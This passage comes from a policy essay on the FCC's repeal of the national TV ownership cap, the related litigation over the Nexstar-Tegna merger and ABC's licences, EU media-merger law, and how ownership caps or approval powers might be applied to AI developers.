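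Gomez replies that the 2002 decision depended on a requirement that the FCC regularly review the cap. Congress removed that requirement for the 39 percent cap in 2004. Congress also passed two provisions that make little sense if the FCC was free to drop the cap. One barred the agency from "forbearing" from the limit, which means declining to enforce it. The other gave any company that exceeded 39 percent by acquiring another station two years to come back under the limit.

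Gomez's reading explains more of what Congress wrote, but Carr's has some basis, since Congress could have banned larger holdings outright and did not. Roll Call's *FCC opens door to larger local broadcast ownership groups* (2026) quotes Trusty conceding that "reasonable minds can differ" and hoping that the courts would settle the question. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had said he doubted that the FCC could act without Congress.

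The FCC cannot count on courts to defer to its reading of a statute as the Supreme Court deferred to its policy judgment in *Prometheus*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. Opponents of repeal were making their case under this standard a year before the vote, as NewscastStudio's *Coalition questions FCC authority to modify broadcast ownership rules set by Congress* (2025) recounts.

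Opponents of the FCC's repeal of the national TV ownership cap sued in two federal appeals courts in November, according to Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*. Unions and nonprofit groups asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal while it hears the case. They argue that mergers would close newsrooms and eliminate journalists' jobs before the judges could rule, according to TV Technology's *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*. Two trade groups for cable and satellite companies sued in the D.C. Circuit. They have a financial interest in the cap because larger station owners can charge cable and satellite companies more to carry their channels. The FCC is preparing to vote on its radio ownership limits on 17 December, according to Jacobson (2026), in *TV Cap Lawsuits Offer Radio a Legal Preview*.

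### Nexstar and Tegna

In March 2026, before the FCC repealed the cap, its Media Bureau waived it so that Nexstar, a large owner of local stations, could buy a competitor, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. President Trump supported the deal. The purchase would increase Nexstar's stations from 164 to 265, according to the L.A. Times' *FCC votes in favor of lifting limits on TV station ownership*. The campaign group Free Press says the combined company would reach 80 percent of American households, as reported in Common Dreams' *Coalition Files Emergency Motion to Stop Trump FCC From Unleashing Media Consolidation*.

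Opponents struggled to get a court to review the waiver. The bureau's staff had granted it, and the opponents asked the agency's commissioners to reconsider. Three months later, the commissioners had not acted. In July, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the opponents' appeals because it had no power to hear them until the commissioners acted.

An antitrust lawsuit worked faster. Several states and the satellite company DirecTV sued in California, and in April Judge Troy Nunley issued a preliminary injunction that bars Nexstar and Tegna from combining their operations. The companies still put three Nexstar officials on Tegna's board without telling him. Nunley rebuked them and ruled that people affiliated with Nexstar could not serve on the board, according to Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*.

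Nexstar has proposed keeping Tegna's stations in 31 markets separate and merging the rest. At a hearing on 17 November, Ninth Circuit judges asked how the separate stations could operate independently (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Probes Nexstar Plan To Carve Out Tegna Stations*). The lawsuit does not depend on the television cap, so the repeal should have little effect on it.

### The reasons for repeal and the charge of favouritism

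Carr mainly argues that local stations need scale to survive. Streaming services and social networks are allowed to reach every American household, while the cap limited station owners to 39 percent. He also says the FCC's old ban on owning both a newspaper and a station in the same community contributed to the closure of nearly 3,500 newspapers. The ban seems unlikely to have been a major cause, because anyone without a local station could still invest in a newspaper, and much of the industry's advertising moved to the internet.

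Owning more stations does not reliably lead a company to produce more local news. Sinclair cut local coverage at the stations it bought, while Nexstar increased it. This contrast gives some support to judging each buyer separately and weakens Gomez's general prediction of harm.

In its draft order, the FCC argues that the cap did nothing to promote viewpoint diversity, because a buyer from another city leaves the number of local owners unchanged. It measures diversity by the number of local voices, and "not by any particular mix or composition of viewpoints". This measure lets the agency avoid judging opinions, but it doesn't account for purchases like Sinclair's, which made stations in different cities more alike.

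Critics say the new approach will let the administration reward its friends. Matt Wood of Free Press accuses Carr of encouraging mergers by companies that Trump considers allies, according to Scripps News. The strongest evidence that the FCC treats owners differently for political reasons is its treatment of Disney, which owns the ABC network. In April 2026, one day after Trump demanded that ABC fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, the FCC ordered an early review of the licences of Disney's eight stations. None was due for renewal before 2028.

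On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan halted the review, finding that ABC was likely to prove it was retaliation. She counted 11 occasions on which Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation*. The FCC says it was investigating possible employment discrimination and expects to win. AliKhan's ruling is preliminary and concerns licences, not mergers, though the FCC decides both.

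ABC's lawyers say the pressure had already changed what the network broadcast. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that ABC put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and that its talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the autumn elections. The lawyers had an interest in showing harm, but ABC did make these changes, and viewers lost the broadcasts before any judge intervened.

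The FCC already had discretion before the repeal. It had to approve every transfer of a broadcasting licence, and it waived the cap for Nexstar while the cap was still in force. The repeal removed the need to justify an exception, which makes a favourable decision easier to give and so more valuable to seek. Some of Trump's supporters in the media also object to removing the cap. The conservative channel Newsmax told a Senate committee that the cap was one of the last meaningful protections for competition and diversity, though Newsmax too has a commercial motive, because Nexstar owns a rival news channel.

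### European merger reviews

European Union law also relies on judging media mergers individually, but it sets out what the reviewers must consider. Under Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, every member state must assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism and editorial independence, separately from the ordinary competition review. The authorities must consider the effect on public opinion, the safeguards for editorial independence, and whether the companies could survive without the merger. A board of national media regulators can give an opinion on mergers that affect the wider European market, but it cannot overrule the national authority.

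The act covers mergers that involve a media company or an online platform that gives access to media content, so it would apply if an AI developer bought a newspaper. It might also apply to a merger between two developers, depending on whether their chatbots count as such platforms.

The EU's Court of Justice has also found a fixed limit too crude. An Italian law barred a company with more than 40 percent of the country's electronic communications revenue from earning more than 10 percent of the revenue in a broader market that included the media. Vincent Bolloré's company, Vivendi, held large stakes in Telecom Italia and the broadcaster Mediaset, so the Italian regulator told it to reduce one of them. In 2020, the court ruled that the limit unjustifiably restricted Vivendi's freedom to do business in another member state. It accepted that protecting pluralism was a legitimate aim, but said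 the percentages did not show whether a company could influence what the media published.

A European cap on AI developers could fail for the same reason if it measured only revenue. A company could earn a great deal by renting out computing power without influencing any model's answers, and another with little revenue could supply the model behind many popular chatbots.

### From buying models to approving their owners

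In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and be charged for replacing its model. The order applies only to models the government buys, and it says the government should be reluctant to regulate the private market. The government, like any customer, may reject a product, and a developer can refuse the terms if it is willing to lose the sales.

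A developer would find it harder to do without ownership approval. Suppose it needs $20 billion from a new investor to train its next model, and a law requires an agency to approve any investment that large. The agency could delay its decision until the developer promised that its models would be "neutral" as the order defines it. That promise would affect the answers all users get, not only those federal employees get.

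Something similar happened in television in July 2025, when the FCC approved the film company Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS. Skydance had promised that CBS would represent a range of viewpoints and that an ombudsman would examine complaints of bias. Earlier that month, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. Both companies had strong reasons to please the government, though these events do not prove that the payment bought the approval. If the FCC had ordered CBS to balance its opinions, CBS could have cited *Moody* in court, but a company that volunteers the same promise to complete a merger has no reason to sue.

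Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters would create this kind of power over every AI company, and the Sanders bill would give officials votes inside the largest ones. A fixed cap on one owner's share of the market would leave officials much less to bargain with, provided the law also defined how to measure the market. Congress would have to state explicitly that only a new law could change the cap, to avoid another dispute like the one over the 39 percent cap.

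If some deals still need approval, the law could bar the agency from considering a model's opinions or accepting promises about them. It could also require a written decision from the agency's leaders by a set date, so opponents would not be stuck as they were in the Tegna case. States and competitors should have the right to enforce the cap, since a government that favours a company is unlikely to sue it.

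These protections have drawbacks. A fixed cap would block harmless mergers as well as harmful ones, and Congress might take years to update it after the technology changed. Lawmakers could reduce the second problem by making the cap expire unless Congress renewed it, but a developer near the cap would then have a strong reason to lobby against renewal.
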